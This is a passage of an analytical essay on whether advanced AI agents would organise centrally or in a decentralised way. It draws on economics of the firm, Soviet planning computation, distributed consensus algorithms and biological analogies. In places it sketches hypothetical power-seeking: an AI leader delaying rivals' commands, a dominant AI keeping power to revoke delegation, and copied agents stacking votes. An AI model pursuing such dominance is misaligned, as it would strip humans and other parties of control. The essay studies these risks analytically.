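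The headquarters and the two managers divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join. Three parties can join in six orders. In two of them, a given manager joins last and adds to the output of the whole group. In one, the manager joins second, after the headquarters. In the other three, the manager joins before the headquarters, and since in the model the managers cannot combine without it, the manager adds only what it can produce alone. These cases therefore have weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

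Two parameters describe the technology. The coordination multiplier λ, which is at least 1, measures how much more a party's effort yields when the headquarters can use both branches together instead of one. The local autonomy parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a manager's yield that remains if the manager runs its own branch without the headquarters. Let v be the yield of a little extra effort by a manager who works with the headquarters but can use only its own branch.

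| Who cooperates | Weight | Yield of the manager's effort, central ownership | Yield, local ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1/3 | The same under both | The same under both |
| This manager and the headquarters | 1/6 | λv | v |
| This manager alone | 1/2 | 0 | αv |

The first row cancels out, so a manager has a stronger incentive under central ownership if λv/6 is greater than v/6 + αv/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α. The headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the branches, because it can then use them even if the managers walk away. Each party receives only part of what its effort produces, so all of them invest too little, and strengthening everyone's incentives raises the total surplus. Central ownership therefore gives more surplus than local ownership if λ exceeds 1 + 3α, which is Proposition 1.

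Suppose α is 0.2, so that a manager alone achieves a fifth of what it achieves with the headquarters. The threshold is then 1.6. With v set to 1, the last two rows give a manager who owns its branch an incentive of 1/6 + 0.1, or about 0.27. Under central ownership the incentive is λ/6, which is 0.30 if λ is 1.8 and about 0.23 if λ is 1.4. With λ at 1.4, managers would work harder as owners, but central ownership could still be better overall if the headquarters' effort matters enough, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

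To represent Hayek's argument, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give each manager a second asset, local knowledge. Nobody else can own this knowledge, and the branch is worthless without it. A headquarters with only one manager on its side can no longer use the other branch, so λv in the table becomes v. On its own it can use neither branch. The headquarters' incentives are now the same under both kinds of ownership, while the managers keep their extra αv/2 if they own the branches. In the example, the managers get about 0.27 as owners and 0.17 otherwise. Proposition 2 states that managers should own the assets that go with knowledge they cannot transfer, however large λ is.

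AI weakens the premise of Proposition 2 by making more knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe software that digitises archives and operational records, and systems that learn tacit skills from recordings of experts at work. AI also finds patterns that no person could list, as in fraud detection. Hayek's shopkeeper knew which customers were loyal to which goods, but Walmart's headquarters can now extract much of this from its sales data. Once local knowledge can move, headquarters can own it along with the branch, and Proposition 1 applies again.

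Knowledge can also move from headquarters to the branches. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that if AI puts headquarters' expertise into a form that managers can use, local ownership may become workable where it was not before. They expect the gains from coordination to outweigh this benefit when the branches depend heavily on each other.

Two features of the model limit what it can show about AI systems. First, everyone eventually cooperates under both kinds of ownership, and a given amount of effort produces the same output under both, so ownership matters only through incentives. The model therefore does not address Hayek's worry that a central authority would make worse decisions because it lacked the facts. Second, the model rules out deals between managers that bypass the headquarters, so it cannot be used to test Wentworth's forecast that capable agents will coordinate directly. Brynjolfsson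 and Hitzig defend a hub on the ground that it needs far fewer links than a group in which every manager deals with every other. This is the difficulty of group size that Johnson described, and it probably matters less for software than for people.

### Limited attention at the centre

Even if all knowledge could travel, somebody would have to process it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend their model to N managers and a headquarters that can handle only K of their assets at a time. If the managers are alike, central ownership gives more surplus when

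λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 managers and α still at 0.2, a headquarters that can handle all 100 assets needs a λ of only about 1.2. One that can handle 50 needs 2.4, and one that can handle 10 needs 12. AI raises this capacity, K, by letting one decision-maker read far more at once and look up the rest. The model is crude here because, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge, it applies the same multiplier however many assets the headquarters coordinates.

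The formula also shows why Tabarrok's argument matters. It contains the ratio of N to K, so a planner that handles ten times as many assets gains nothing if the number of assets that need coordinating also grows tenfold. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe at length how AI increases K but do not model its effect on N. An economy with billions of AI agents might have vastly more to coordinate than the present one, and nobody seems to know whether N or K would grow faster.

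Several factors would still favour local decisions. People may keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that this conflicts with the premise of an AI that can do all cognitive work. Physical limits would apply even to an economy run entirely by machines. Signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover has to act on its own, and trading programs gain from running on computers near the exchange. Machines also cannot write contracts that cover every contingency, so when something unexpected happens, an agent on the spot may need the right to decide. The law may also require human judges or pilots, and people may want them even where the law does not require them.

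Brynjolfsson and Hitzig nevertheless expect such cases to account for a shrinking share of the economy if communication and processing become orders of magnitude faster. They also acknowledge that local decisions may do better in turbulent periods. This is a large exception, because Hayek thought that economic problems arise only from change, and the arrival of very capable AI would presumably bring a lot of change.

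Their early evidence comes mainly from American retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields built a system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Its co-founder said that managers were there to execute the plan, not make it. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each shop stocked. The four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

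The Mrs. Fields and Walmart cases show that information technology can move decisions upwards inside a firm. The figures on concentration are weaker evidence, because a firm can grow for many reasons and still leave its branches free to decide. Walmart also negotiates with outside suppliers, so its planning takes place inside a market. Almost all of this evidence predates current AI. The exception is an experiment in which Anthropic let a language model run a small shop, and the shop lost money.

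### What computation can settle

Knowledge aside, the sheer amount of arithmetic might defeat a planner. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how long it would take to plan the Soviet economy by linear programming. This method, which the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich helped to invent, finds the mix of outputs with the highest total value that the available resources allow. For n variables and m constraints, the best algorithms need a number of steps roughly proportional to

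(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε),

where ε is the error that the planners are willing to accept. If the constraints increase in step with the variables, the work grows like n^3.5. A problem a thousand times bigger therefore takes about 30 billion times as much work.

By one count the Soviet Union made 12 million different products in 1983. Shalizi generously supposed that a desktop computer could optimise 12 million variables in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk doesn't help someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in two places as two variables. With only a thousand places there are 12 billion variables, and the same computer would need about a thousand years to produce a single plan. Accepting a rougher plan saves little time, because computing time depends only logarithmically on the permitted error. Shalizi knew of no faster method that would compute only prices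 and leave the rest to firms.

The calculation shows that detailed planning takes a great deal of computation, not that it is impossible. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the work of solving it grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. Linear programming meets that standard, so Gillis's point about P and NP does not apply to it. A machine a thousand times faster would cut Shalizi's thousand years to one. A thousand ordinary machines might not, because dividing the work efficiently requires an economy with a very special structure. In a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi wrote that the difficulties are "about scale, not principle". He thinks planning is entirely possible in limited domains, and that these will grow as computing power does.

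Faster machines would not remove all the obstacles he described. Many activities have fixed costs, as when an airline must fly a plane from Moscow to Novosibirsk however few passengers it carries. This breaks the assumptions of linear programming, and nobody has a general method for solving the resulting problems efficiently. Gillis's argument about complexity is stronger here. But fixed costs also tend to produce monopolies, which undermines the proof that markets reach the best outcome. Planners also need honest reports about what each factory can do, and people have reasons to lie to them.

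A planner might try to save time by splitting the economy into many small problems and giving each to a separate processor. Shalizi observes that each processor would then be much like a firm, and that the mismatches between their plans would resemble the disorder of a market. To work well, the processors would have to take account of each other through prices or quantities. A central computer, whoever owned it, might therefore end up decentralising its own calculations.

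Simulations do not yet help much in comparing the two systems. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, ran a computational planner and two simulated markets in the same artificial economies. The planner's average welfare loss in the main runs was 0.10, compared with 0.31 and 0.27 for the markets. Fernández Salguero warns that several design choices favoured the planner. It could use the table of which industries need which inputs, while the market firms could not. In one representative economy, about 41 per cent of sectors had no firm assigned to them. The result is therefore little evidence that planning works better.

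### Ruling without a perfect plan

Gillis's superintelligent Stalin fails to satisfy everybody's desires perfectly, but so do markets. Hayek thought that market adjustments were probably never perfect in the economist's sense, and admired them for moving people in the right direction. Arguing from "no perfect plan" to "no central planner" therefore holds planners to a standard that no arrangement meets. The efficiency case against a planner depends on whether it would do worse than the alternatives actually available.

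Even that comparison may have no bearing on who would rule. The real Stalin's planners wasted resources on a huge scale, and he stayed in power until he died. Inefficiency threatens a ruler if competitors can exploit it, as Wentworth argued when he said that autocracies fall behind market economies. A ruler with no competitors could waste a great deal and still stay in power.

A central authority also need not plan in detail. Hayek concluded that a central planner would have to find some way of leaving decisions to the "man on the spot". A central bank sets certain prices and leaves firms to respond, which Shalizi counts as a kind of planning that his calculation does not cover. A dominant AI could similarly let local agents trade within limits it chose. The knowledge problem gives such an AI a reason to delegate decisions, but not to give up the power to take them back.

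The strength of Hayek's argument also depends on what the AI wants. Shalizi points out that planners must decide how many towels are worth one more nappy, and must make the same kind of decision for every product. Nobody knows a satisfactory way to do this for a whole society. Firms can plan because they have a clear and narrow aim, which is profit. An AI that wanted to give people what they want would face the full difficulty, because it would need a lot of information that only those people have. An AI with a simple goal of its own, such as converting as much energy as possible into computation, would mostly need facts about physics and engineering, and human preferences would matter to it only where people got in its way. Hayek's argument is therefore weakest against this second kind of AI, which people have more reason to fear.

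(Gillis also appeals to complexity to argue that people could resist such a ruler, and doubts that a very capable mind would keep such a simple goal. Those are separate claims, which do not depend on how well it could plan.)

### Why AI agents might still form firms

Market economies already contain a lot of central direction. In a passage that Shalizi quotes, Herbert Simon imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope showed firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor would have seen mostly green in either the United States or the Soviet Union, because most people worked inside organisations. In 1937 Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets coordinate people so well. He answered that using a market has costs, because buyers must find sellers, agree on terms and enforce them. A firm expands until organising one more task internally costs as much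 as buying it from outside.

The same rule can apply inside one AI system. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) considers a design in which a system's modules compete with each other, but argues against making every parameter a competitor. If every artificial neuron had to compete with every other, the overhead would swamp the useful computation.

AI agents could make contracts very cheaply. *The Headless Firm* (2026) infers that firms may shrink as markets become less costly to use, though unevenly, because a company that invests in something only one partner can use has little bargaining power with that partner. But the same agents could also make management cheaper, and a firm will choose whichever option costs less after both costs have fallen. Suppose a task costs a firm 8 to organise internally and 10 to buy from outside. If AI reduces these costs to 3 and 2, the firm will buy.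 If it reduces them to 2 and 3, the firm will keep the task, even though contracting has become much cheaper.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give reasons to think that the cost of internal organisation could fall very far. They start from a question Frank Knight raised in 1933: since monopoly is so profitable, why doesn't one big firm produce everything? Economists have blamed slow communication, shirking employees, bureaucracy and the difficulty of passing on knowledge. To Hadfield and Koh, these limits seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI. Like Genewein and colleagues, they stress how fast AI agents can communicate. They add that developers could in principle give agents goals that leave no temptation to shirk. When one agent learns to do a job better, its firm can copy the improvement to all the others, so a bigger firm may have lower costs.

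In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, firms can merge or split. As AI makes it cheaper to maintain different capabilities within one firm, and as different markets come to need similar capabilities, the model's economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones. This supports Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction that firms will grow, but a few large firms would still be several powerful parties rather than a single directing mind. If one firm absorbed all the others, it would lose the outside prices that firms now use to judge their own plans, and would face Mises's original objection.

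The case for giant firms also depends on developers being able to give agents the goals they intend. Hadfield and Koh stress in the same chapter that people cannot be sure what an AI agent is optimising. If that remains true, a firm with a million agents would have to keep checking that they were pursuing the intended goals. The work of checking them could limit the firm's size, much as supervising human employees does.

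Even agents that never cheat would have other difficulties working together. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) describes those that arise when one agent hands a task to another. The first has to pass on the context, usually in compressed form, its meaning may change along the way, and someone has to verify the result. These difficulties arise inside firms as well as between them, so they seem to favour giving the whole task to one capable agent, if it can manage it, over using either a market or a chain of command.

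A firm of copies would also tend to repeat its mistakes everywhere. Hadfield and Koh note that copied agents can make the same error within and between firms, so the errors do not cancel out. Automated trading probably worsened the Flash Crash of 2010, which wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices in fifteen minutes. Markets are also exposed to shared errors if the traders all run the same model. Hayek could assume that people in different places would judge differently, but a market of near-identical agents might lack much of the variety his argument relies on.

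Low contracting costs also require more than drafting contracts quickly. In one experiment that Hadfield and Koh describe, learning agents cooperated better when they could make formal contracts with each other. Outside a laboratory, contracts leave gaps, which people fill with shared norms and the prospect of future business. People can also identify the other party, look up its record and take it to court. Hadfield and Koh observe that AI agents lack such a system of identity and registration. An agent would have little reason to rely on a contract unless something made the other side perform it. A firm that owns all its agents and can change or stop them at will needs contracts much less, which gives it an advantage over the market as long as AI agents lack these institutions.

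## Computer networks, brains and colonies as analogies

Firms and markets are human institutions, and AI agents may need neither. Writers who expect AI systems to organise themselves without central authority often compare them to computer networks, brains or ant colonies. Judging such a comparison requires knowing which property the two systems share, what causes it in the more familiar system, and whether the same cause is present in AI systems.

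The cause of coordination matters because the same behaviour can arise with or without a central controller. A flock of starlings turns together without a leader because each bird adjusts its flight to a handful of its nearest neighbours. Drones that follow the same rule will turn together for the same reason. But a control tower could also make the drones turn together by steering each one by radio, and someone watching from the ground could not tell the difference.

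Computer networks are a better analogy for AI systems than brains or colonies, because AI agents run on them. Machines crash and messages arrive late whatever the software is for. Theorems about these problems apply to very intelligent agents too, as long as the theorems' assumptions hold.

The simplest argument for a centre is that it requires fewer connections. If 1,000 agents each link to a hub, they need 1,000 links. If every agent links directly to every other, they need 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig defend a headquarters partly on this ground. But there are many arrangements between these two. If each agent has ten links to others chosen at random, the group needs only 5,000 links, and a message can usually reach any agent in about four steps. A hub also has drawbacks that the link count leaves out. If each agent sends another agent one message a second, the hub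 must receive and forward 1,000 messages a second, and if it crashes, no agent can reach any other.

### How five servers choose a leader

Engineers often keep the hub but let the other machines replace it when it fails. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, a method for keeping identical copies of a log on several servers, typically five. The log is a list of commands in a fixed order. One server, the leader, adds commands to the log, sends them to the others, and regularly sends a short signal, called a heartbeat, to show that it is still running. Raft divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader. Suppose server A is leading in term 7 and crashes.

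1. Each follower has a timer, set at random to between 150 and 300 milliseconds, which it restarts whenever it hears from the leader. Now that A is silent, the timers run down, and C's runs out first.
2. C starts term 8, votes for itself and asks the other servers for their votes.
3. Each server votes for only one candidate per term, and refuses any candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. B, D and E vote for C, which needed three votes out of five and now has four.
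4. C sends heartbeats and starts taking commands. It treats a command as settled once three servers, including itself, have stored it.
5. D crashes too. B, C and E are still a majority of the five, so work continues. If C had crashed instead, B, D and E could have elected a new leader.
6. A restarts as a follower and copies what it missed. If A had only lost its connection and still been acting as leader, the others would have rejected its messages because of their old term number, and A would have stepped down.

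The method works because any two groups of three servers out of five have at least one member in common. That member votes only once per term, so two candidates cannot both win the same term. The overlap also protects the log. For each settled command, any majority that elects a leader includes a server that has stored it, and that server will not vote for a candidate that lacks it. If three servers crash, the other two cannot form a majority, so they cannot settle any more commands until another server returns.

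Sometimes two timers run out almost together and the vote splits. Each server then waits a new random interval before trying again. When Ongaro and Ousterhout removed the randomness in a test, repeated split votes made elections last more than ten seconds. With five milliseconds of randomness, the median time without a working leader was 287 milliseconds.

Ongaro and Ousterhout originally planned to give each server a fixed rank, so that a candidate would give way to any higher-ranked rival, as hens do in a pecking order. This kept causing problems. For example, if a higher-ranked server failed and a lower-ranked one stood for election too soon afterwards, it could set the election back. They dropped the ranks because random timers were easier to understand. Wentworth regards ranking as simple enough for animals to use, but in this case random timing was even simpler and worked better.

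Paxos, an older method for getting servers to agree, treats them as equals at its core, but Ongaro and Ousterhout observe that few practical systems work this way, because electing a leader first makes a long series of decisions simpler and faster. Gilbert and Lynch report in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* that the minimum information about crashes that machines need to reach agreement is essentially what a leader-election service would give them. Agents that can reliably agree on shared decisions can therefore also choose a temporary coordinator, and they probably will if it saves time.

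Such a coordinator is very different from a ruler. A Raft leader completely controls the log, and even makes followers delete entries that conflict with its own. But the commands come from clients outside the cluster, the leader gains nothing from its position, and it steps down as soon as it receives a message with a higher term number.

A Raft leader steps down because programmers wrote that rule. An AI agent with its own goals might want to remain leader, perhaps to delay its rivals' commands. Raft has no defence against this, because it assumes that servers fail only by stopping, not by sending false messages. Raft is therefore good evidence that equals benefit from passing information through one point, but it provides hardly any evidence about whether an agent at that point would gain power over the rest.

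### Limits on agreement

A machine that receives no messages from another cannot tell whether the other has crashed or is just slow. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that if messages can take any length of time and one machine may stop without warning, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the others will ever agree on a yes or a no.

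Their proof calls a situation open if the group could still reach either answer. If no starting situation were open, the machines' initial opinions would always settle the result in advance. A set of opinions that leads to no could then be changed, one machine at a time, into a set that leads to yes, and at some point changing a single machine's opinion would change the result. But if that machine crashes before sending anything, its opinion never reaches the others, so they must give the same answer either way. This contradicts the assumption, so at least one starting situation is open. The rest of the proof shows that an unlucky pattern of delays can always lead from one open situation to another, even if every message eventually arrives, so the group may never decide.

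This theorem does not favour central control, since a group that leaves every decision to one fixed machine will wait forever if that machine crashes. Fischer and colleagues state that the theorem does not rule out practical solutions, such as procedures that reach agreement with probability 1. Raft uses time limits. Its log stays correct however late messages arrive, but if messages are too slow, the servers may fail to keep a leader, which stops the work.

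Agents that can tolerate some disagreement have an easier task. Gilbert and Lynch describe a version of the problem in which the group may end up with as many as k different answers. Even with unlimited delays, the machines can guarantee this if and only if fewer than k of them can crash. If three may crash, for instance, they can guarantee a limit of four answers but not three.

Under the CAP theorem, no service can guarantee both correct answers and a response to every request if its network may split. The letters stand for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. In Gilbert and Lynch's proof, a client changes a record on one server while that server is cut off from the rest. Another client then asks one of the other servers for the record. That server has no way to detect the change, so it must either answer and risk being wrong, or wait for the connection to return. According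 to *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015), people knew of this trade-off in the 1970s and rediscovered it when the web made it commercially important.

Services make this choice differently. Google's Chubby, which other Google systems use to coordinate access to shared files, puts correct answers first and becomes unavailable if its servers lose contact with one another. Web caches put speed first and sometimes deliver an outdated page. An airline could use slightly old data while a flight is mostly empty and require fresher data as it fills up. A society of AI agents would probably need strict consistency for a register of who owns which computers, since two agents that both claimed a machine could come into conflict. It could manage with outdated price lists. A central authority would not remove the trade-off, because agents could lose contact with it.

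Computers that send false messages are harder to cope with than computers that crash. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around an enemy city who must all attack or all retreat, although some may be traitors. With three generals, a single traitor can defeat any procedure. Suppose the commander orders an attack, and the second lieutenant, a traitor, tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant would hear the same things if the commander were the traitor and had given the two lieutenants opposite orders. He cannot tell these situations apart, so he has to obey the commander in both, and a loyal second lieutenant would have to do the same. A treacherous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

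A fourth general makes agreement possible. Each of the three lieutenants tells the others what the commander told him, then follows the majority. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f that are faulty or deceptive, so a group of 1,000 agents can withstand 333 such members. If members could fail only by crashing, and messages eventually started arriving on time, the same group could lose 499 and still agree.

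Lamport and colleagues also show that the limit disappears if nobody can forge a signed message, because a lieutenant can then prove what the commander told him. Agents can already sign messages using ordinary cryptography, which is encouraging for coordination without a trusted centre. But anyone who can easily copy an agent could enter 600 copies in a group of 1,000 and win every vote. Signatures would not prevent this, and the honest members would agree on the result the copies chose. Copies may also share a flaw that makes hundreds of agents fail at the same time.

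### Spreading news without a leader

Agents that only need to keep each other informed can do so without electing a leader. In 1987 Alan Demers and colleagues at Xerox described how to keep copies of a database up to date by imitating the spread of a disease. In such methods, now called gossip protocols, each machine regularly picks another at random and sends it any new updates. The number of machines that have an update roughly doubles each round at first, then grows more slowly as more messages go to machines that already have it. An update reaches all 1,000 machines in a network of that size in about 17 rounds, and all machines in a network of a million in about 34. No machine is essential, and if half of them crash, the rest carry on.

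Gossip spreads facts, but it does not settle conflicts between them. If two agents sell the last seat on a flight at nearly the same moment, news of both sales will spread equally well. The agents could follow a rule that the earlier sale counts, but one buyer would then find out later that the seat is gone.

Bitcoin, the digital currency, has no permanent centre, but it does need a series of brief leaders. Its computers spread news of payments by gossip, and one of them then decides which payments go into the next batch and in what order. They compete for this role by solving a puzzle, and the winner holds it for a single batch, which takes about ten minutes on average.

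### Distance

However agents organise themselves, their signals cannot travel faster than light. Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres from Earth. Light covers 300,000 kilometres a second, so a message and its reply take 2 × 225,000,000 / 300,000 = 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes. An agent on Mars that made 1,000 decisions a second would make 1.5 million before it received a reply. Ongaro and Ousterhout recommend that servers wait about ten times as long as one exchange of messages before they replace a leader that has stopped responding. A cluster that needed votes from both planets would therefore be idle for about four hours whenever its leader crashed.

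The engineers could put three of the five servers on Earth. Those three could make every decision among themselves in milliseconds, but the two on Mars would need them for any decision. Making decisions quickly on Mars would require a separate cluster there. Gilbert and Lynch describe a similar division on a smaller scale, in which a site such as Craigslist might keep Californian listings on the west coast of the United States and listings for eastern cities on the east coast. Designers can repeat this division at several levels, with close agreement inside small regions and looser agreement between large ones.

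Distance forces agents to decide locally, but they may still be carrying out someone else's policy. Spanish viceroys in the Americas waited months for letters from Madrid and still governed in the king's name. They could also set aside a royal order with the formula "I obey but do not comply", so the delay weakened the king's control. A distant AI centre could give its outposts standing instructions or run copies of itself there. Its control would then depend on whether the copies kept the same goals.

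### Brains and ant colonies

The biological analogies are older and more political. W. Grey Walter, a British neurophysiologist who built some of the first autonomous robots, wrote in the magazine *Anarchy* in 1963 that there is "no boss in the brain". He thought that if people had to compare brains with political systems, the brain would illustrate both the capacity and the limitations of an anarcho-syndicalist community, which is run by federations of workers.

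Walter was right that no single cell directs the others. But brain cells all descend from one fertilised egg, carry nearly the same genes and die if the body dies, so a neuron gains no evolutionary advantage by cheating its neighbours. The parts of a single AI system that developers train together for one purpose are in a similar position, but agents working for rival companies are not. The analogy also covers only what happens inside a mind, and a person whose brain has no central controller can still rule others as a dictator.

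Ant colonies work without commands for a similar reason. The biologist Deborah Gordon found that harvester ants adjust how many of them look for food without any oversight. A waiting forager is more likely to leave the nest if others keep coming back with seeds. The queen lays eggs and gives no orders. Most workers never reproduce, so they pass on their genes mainly by helping to raise the queen's offspring. Interests diverge more in honeybees, whose workers can lay eggs. Other workers usually eat those eggs, so some coercion appears even in insect colonies when interests conflict.

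Both analogies therefore describe teams in the economists' sense, groups whose members share a goal. They make it plausible that a million AI copies with one goal could coordinate without a commander. They are poor evidence about whether separate groups with different goals could do so. Ant colonies of many species, for example, fight their neighbours over territory.

In *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, the science journalist Morris (2025) argues that intelligence arises in nested, self-organising networks and that treating it as a centralised privilege of human brains is scientifically indefensible. She regards biological comparisons as evidence about AI rather than mere analogies, because she thinks a principle that appears in very different materials probably reflects something universal. She lists about a dozen properties, such as learning, autonomy and self-organisation,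 and finds most or all of them in trees, slime moulds, octopuses, economies and AI.

The properties on this list are too general to support a conclusion about rulers. A military dictatorship also learns, adapts and preserves itself. Morris adds that there are precedents for intelligences giving up dominance in favour of a stable balance, and cites work on symbiosis. But the best-known symbiosis had a different outcome. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. Over time they lost most of their genes or passed them to the cell's nucleus, and they can no longer live alone.

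Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, describe society as a network with the qualities of an organism, such as self-regulation. They foresee a world of many kinds of intelligence that governs itself through fluid coalitions instead of fixed hierarchies such as nation states. They model these coalitions on open-source software projects, art biennials and academic collaborations. Many open-source projects have a maintainer with the final say, although dissatisfied contributors can copy the code and start again. The forecast relies mainly on abundance, which they expect to remove the need to compete for resources. If capable AI systems still compete for energy and computing power, society's resemblance to an organism will not produce this kind of self-government.

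A similar difficulty arises in Schmalzried's *A philosophical and ontological perspective on Artificial General Intelligence and the Metaverse* (2024). He considers decentralised governance a precondition for stable AGI, but also suggests that an AGI would treat the Earth as its body and human beings as its cells. Cells in a body have very little independence. The body routinely destroys those that grow for their own benefit, and when it fails, the result is cancer. The comparison is therefore probably a poor one for anyone who wants AI systems and people to live as free equals.

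### Simon's watchmakers

Herbert Simon offered a reason to expect complex systems to have levels even if no one designs them that way. His *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep interrupting them by telephone. Tempus builds each watch in one piece, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

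Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch without interruption with probability 0.99^1000, or about 4 times in 100,000. Hora finishes a ten-part unit without interruption with probability 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent of the time, but needs 111 units for each watch. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. Counting every step, including repeated ones, gives about 2.3 million steps per watch for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio closer to 2,000. Hora is far faster on either estimate.

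Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within each unit and weakly between units. One of his examples was a building in which heat spreads quickly within a room and slowly through the walls. Each room's temperature depends almost entirely on what happens inside it over a few minutes, but over many hours it also depends on the other rooms, though only on their average temperatures. Regional computer clusters are similar, with constant communication within each region and only summaries passing between regions.

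The cause Simon identified probably applies to AI agents. An agent that makes a fatal error in 1 per cent of its steps will almost never complete a task of 1,000 steps in one run, but it can make steady progress if it checks and saves its work every ten steps. Very capable agents would make fewer errors, but they might also attempt much longer tasks. This is a reason to expect agents to divide their work into nested parts, though not necessarily to put some agents in charge of others. Simon used "hierarchy" for any system made of subsystems within subsystems, even if, as in Hora's watches, no part was subordinate to another.

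### Networks with costly connections

Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, tested another possible cause of nesting, a penalty on connections. They simulated the evolution of small artificial neural networks with eight inputs and one output. The networks had to solve a logic problem that splits into smaller ones. A network could combine the inputs in pairs, combine the results in pairs, and then combine those, but it could also solve the problem without these stages. In some runs, selection favoured only correct answers. In others, it also favoured fewer and shorter connections. Each version had 30 runs, with 1,000 networks evolving for 25,000 generations.

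Without a connection cost, the networks did not become hierarchical, even though the problem was hierarchical. They tended to mix all the inputs together at once. With a cost, they evolved nested modules that solved the smaller problems, and they found good solutions in fewer generations, although the final scores were similar. Successful networks that had evolved with a connection cost also adapted faster to a new but related problem.

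Modularity alone might have explained these results, so Mengistu and colleagues ran a version of the experiment that penalised modularity but kept the connection cost. The networks still became more hierarchical than those evolved without a connection cost, and they adapted faster. The team also generated thousands of random networks and found that those with low connection costs tended to be hierarchical even without selection. Part of the effect is therefore geometric, because a sparse network has fewer ways to connect its nodes to one another.

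Mengistu and colleagues measure hierarchy by how much a network's parts differ in the share of the network their signals can reach. They point out that real brains are hierarchical in this sense and arrange their neurons in ways that save wiring. This does not contradict Walter, because an input that merely passes on data can score highly on this measure without controlling anything. The experiments used only problems with a hierarchical structure and networks in which signals flow in one direction. Mengistu and colleagues acknowledge that having few connections might itself explain some or all of the faster adaptation.

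Whether the result carries over to AI agents depends on the resources each connection uses. Perret and colleagues, who modelled leaders and followers in human groups, found that hierarchy disappeared when one speaker could reach many listeners at once. They defined hierarchy by influence over decisions, while Mengistu and colleagues defined it by the layout of a network, but in both models easier communication weakened the pressure towards hierarchy. Agents can send messages using almost no resources, but reading them takes computation. If 1,000 agents each write one message and everyone reads all the others, that makes 999,000 readings. Agents would save most of this work by forming clusters that exchange summaries, and no cluster would have to obey another.

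## Copies that share a goal

Agents that work from each other's summaries have to be able to trust them. People in organisations often cannot trust what they tell each other, and the anarchist writer Kevin Carson (2020) blames hierarchy. He argues in *An Anarchist Critique of Power Relations within Institutions* that authority lets those at the top shift costs and effort onto those below them and keep the benefits. Superiors and subordinates therefore want different things, and each side has reasons to mislead the other.

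Carson argues that this conflict does two kinds of damage. First, people tell a boss only what seems safe. Workers who find a faster method keep quiet about it, since they expect management to respond with redundancies or a quicker pace. Second, managers cannot trust workers to use their own judgement, so they rely on rules, forms and supervisors. In one of his examples, from New York schools, removing a door catch that made a lavatory hard to use took a long appeal to headquarters.

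Copies that all want the same result would have none of these reasons for secrecy. A copy that found a faster method would report it, since faster work by any copy serves its goal. A copy in charge would gain nothing by shifting burdens onto the others. Threats would also be pointless, because a subordinate that already wants the job done only needs to know what to do.

Carson holds that authority creates the conflict, so he might reply that a copy put in command would stop wanting what the others want. This is plausible for people, who can enjoy a higher salary or an easier day at someone else's expense. A copy would first have to start caring about a benefit it could keep for itself. Unless that happens, his critique gives copies little reason to avoid ranks.

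### What a team still has to solve

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner began developing a theory of such groups in the 1950s. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) describes a team in a world whose state, x, no member sees in full. Member i receives a signal yᵢ that depends on x, and follows a rule αᵢ that turns the signal into an action, aᵢ = αᵢ(yᵢ). All members have the same payoff, ω(x, a₁, …, aₙ). The problem is to find the rules that maximise its average value, given who knows what.

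Under the best set of rules, no member can raise the team's payoff by changing only its own rule. Each member's payoff is the same as the team's, so no member has a reason to break its rule, and nobody has to enforce the rules. Groups with conflicting interests often lack this property, because each member may still gain by cheating on the arrangement that is best for the group.

A team can still get stuck. Suppose two copies each store data in either an old or a new format. The payoff is 1 if both use the old format, 2 if both use the new one, and 0 if they differ. If both use the old format, neither can improve the payoff by switching alone. A coordinator could solve this by announcing when to switch, and would not need the power to punish.

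However, teams don't always need a coordinator. Marschak and Radner also studied management by exception, in which members work independently and call a meeting when one of them notices something abnormal. Their theory can compare the benefits of such arrangements, but as Garicano and Prat point out, it leaves out the effort of passing on information and thinking about it. That effort is the main reason a team might need ranks.

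### Adding a thousand numbers

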